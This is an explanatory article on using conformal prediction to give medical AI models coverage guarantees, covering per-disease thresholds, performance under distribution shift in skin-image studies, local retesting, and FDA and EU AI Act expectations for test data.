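A test may show that a model is wrong for one patient in ten, but not which patients. Conformal prediction turns the model's probabilities into a set of possible diagnoses that is guaranteed to contain the true one with a chosen probability (the coverage), such as 90%.

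Silva-Rodríguez, Fillioux and colleagues (2025), in *Full Conformal Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models*, describe the standard method, split conformal prediction. With 99 patients and a target of 90%, it works as follows:

1. Collect 99 patients with known diagnoses whom nobody used to train the model. They form the calibration set.
2. Give each patient a score that shows how badly the model did. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability it gave to the true diagnosis.
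3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th as the threshold. In general, with $N$ patients and an error rate of $\alpha$, the position is $(N+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up.
4. For a new patient, calculate the score of every possible diagnosis and keep those at or below the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.80, so the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 20%. If the model gives a new patient 50% for pneumonia, 30% for heart failure, 12% for a tumour and 8% for a normal chest, the set contains pneumonia and heart failure.

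The method relies on the new patient coming from the same population as the other 99. The score of the new patient's true diagnosis is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest, in which case the set includes the true diagnosis. A poor model gets the same coverage, but its sets are longer and less useful.

Nine calibration patients are enough for a target of 90% coverage, and 19 for 95%. However, the guarantee only holds on average over all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn. With a 90% target and 99 patients, a particular hospital's coverage will usually be between 83% and 95%, and with 1,000 patients, between 88% and 92%.

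Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz (2025), in *Trustworthy Few-Shot Transfer of Medical VLMs through Split Conformal Prediction*, tested the method on three medical vision-language models, one each for tissue slides, retina photographs and chest X-rays, using nine classification tasks and an average of 16 labelled images per class. With a target of 90%, the sets contained the true class 89.4% of the time, but they included four classes on average, in tasks with between 4 and 19 classes. Raising the target to 95% increased the average to 4.8. The sets were large because the models' zero-shot accuracy was low, at 50.1% on average.

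When Silva-Rodríguez, Fillioux and colleagues also used the labelled calibration images to adapt the model, accuracy rose by an average of 16.9 points, but coverage fell below the target. The adapted model fitted those images better than new ones, which made the threshold too low.

They avoid this by treating the new image like the labelled ones. For each possible diagnosis, the method gives the new image that label, adds it to the labelled set, refits a simple classifier, and checks whether the new image's score is unusually high. This restored coverage to about the target and made the prediction sets up to 27% smaller than without adaptation. It requires one refit per possible diagnosis for every patient. A hospital with enough labelled patients can instead use some to adapt the model and others to set the threshold.

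### Coverage for each disease

Coverage of 90% is an average over all patients. If a disease affects 5% of them, the sets could omit it for all of those patients and still reach 90% overall, provided they cover 95% of everyone else.

The remedy is to calculate a separate threshold for each disease, using only calibration patients who have it. A 95% coverage target then requires at least 19 cases of each disease, or about 1,900 unselected patients if its prevalence is 1%. With fewer cases, the method has to include the disease in every patient's set. The test set of 5,800 patients contains about six cases of a disease that affects one patient in 1,000, which can support at most 86% coverage.

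Akhtar and Tanveer (2026), in *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift*, examined how such thresholds perform on images from elsewhere. They calibrated several methods on HAM10000, a collection of skin images, with a target of 95%, then tested the methods on about 6,000 images from another collection, ISIC 2019, with the same seven diagnoses. The table gives averages over four models, including CLIP, BiomedCLIP and MedSigLIP.

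| Method | Coverage of all patients | Coverage of the worst-covered disease | Diagnoses per set, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 92.7% | 44.0% | 5.95 |
| Separate threshold for each disease | 93.8% | 80.9% | 6.08 |
| Threshold based on similar images (LCP-VLM) | 97.3% | 86.4% | 6.45 |
| CALCoDe | 98.9% | 97.0% | 6.71 |

Separate thresholds guarantee 95% coverage for every disease only if the new patients with that disease resemble the calibration patients. Here they didn't, and coverage fell to 80.9% for the disease with the lowest coverage. Individual models also had large failures that the averages don't show. With BiomedCLIP, LCP-VLM covered 96.4% of all patients but only 77.0% of those with actinic keratosis, a precancerous skin condition. In one such case, the set contained two diagnoses, both wrong.

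CALCoDe, Akhtar and Tanveer's own method, uses one part of the HAM10000 data to find diseases with low coverage and another part to give them more generous thresholds. It leaves images that look too unfamiliar unclassified, and the coverage figures exclude these images, which made up 13% of the total in this test. The disease with the lowest coverage wasn't necessarily rare in the original data and could differ between models, so protecting only rare diseases wouldn't be enough.

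CALCoDe was the only method that reached 95% both across all patients and for the worst disease, with every model and on both outside collections, but it did so by listing nearly every diagnosis. On the second collection, of ordinary clinical photographs, its sets contained an average of 4.99 of the five possible diagnoses. A set of all five always includes the right diagnosis but doesn't help a doctor narrow down the options. Akhtar and Tanveer conclude that adjusting thresholds can't restore distinctions that the embeddings lack.

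### Local and repeated tests

Test-set bounds and conformal prediction hold only if the patients in the test resemble those the model is later used on. A test at one hospital doesn't guarantee anything about performance at another, because shortcuts and distribution shifts can make the model fail there. If the test pools patients from ten hospitals, the guarantee applies to the ten hospitals combined, and the model may still do badly at one of them.

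Even a local test becomes outdated. The covid-19 model did well on 8,239 patients in London, but Riley and colleagues say it needs another test because vaccines and other measures have since been introduced. For diagnostic models, a new scanner or a change in which patients doctors refer could also make an earlier test outdated.

Repeating a full test can take years. PadChest's hospital recorded about 7,400 patients a year, which would include about 74 with a disease that affects 1% of them. Collecting 138 cases would take almost two years, or about 19 years if all the cases had to come from a group that makes up a tenth of the patients.

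A hospital can detect a large drop in sensitivity much sooner. Suppose it checks 20 patients with the disease, about three months' worth, and investigates if the model misses six or more. The chance of an investigation is about 1% if sensitivity is still 90%, and 87% if it has fallen to 60%. This check would still miss small declines, and the hospital has to find out which patients had the disease without relying on the model.

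### What regulators expect

In the United States, the most detailed advice on test data is in the FDA's non-binding draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). It was still a draft in October, when Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it was among the agency's top priorities for the next 12 months.

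In the draft, the FDA recommends keeping test data away from the developers and generally collecting them at different sites from the development data. One site is usually not enough, but three or more in different parts of the United States may be. Developers should fix the study plan beforehand, justify the sample size, and not adjust the model after seeing the results. They should also report results for relevant patient groups and account for repeated images of the same patient.

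The FDA also expects developers to base their main conclusion on a 95% confidence interval instead of the measured value alone, which can greatly increase the number of patients needed. Suppose a developer wants to show that sensitivity is above 85% when the true value is 90%. With 138 cases, the study would fail about half the time, because the measured value is about as likely to fall below 90% as above it. An 80% chance of success requires about 363 cases, or 36,300 unselected patients at a prevalence of 1%.

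Some software rejects poor images before the model sees them. Some of these images may be difficult cases, so leaving them out can make the model look better than it is. The FDA also suggests recalculating the results as if the model had got every rejected image wrong.

Developers can describe in advance the changes they plan to make to a device, and FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) provides final guidance on such plans. Statistically, each changed model is a new classifier, so the old test result no longer applies to it.

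Rules for models that write reports or answer questions are less settled. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices with generative AI and asked for comments on how to evaluate them before approval and monitor them afterwards.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the test data for high-risk systems to be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used. If geography matters for the system's purpose, the data must also reflect the setting where it will be used. High-risk systems include AI medical devices that need an outside body's assessment under the EU's Medical Device Regulation. The requirements were originally due to apply to these devices from August 2027.
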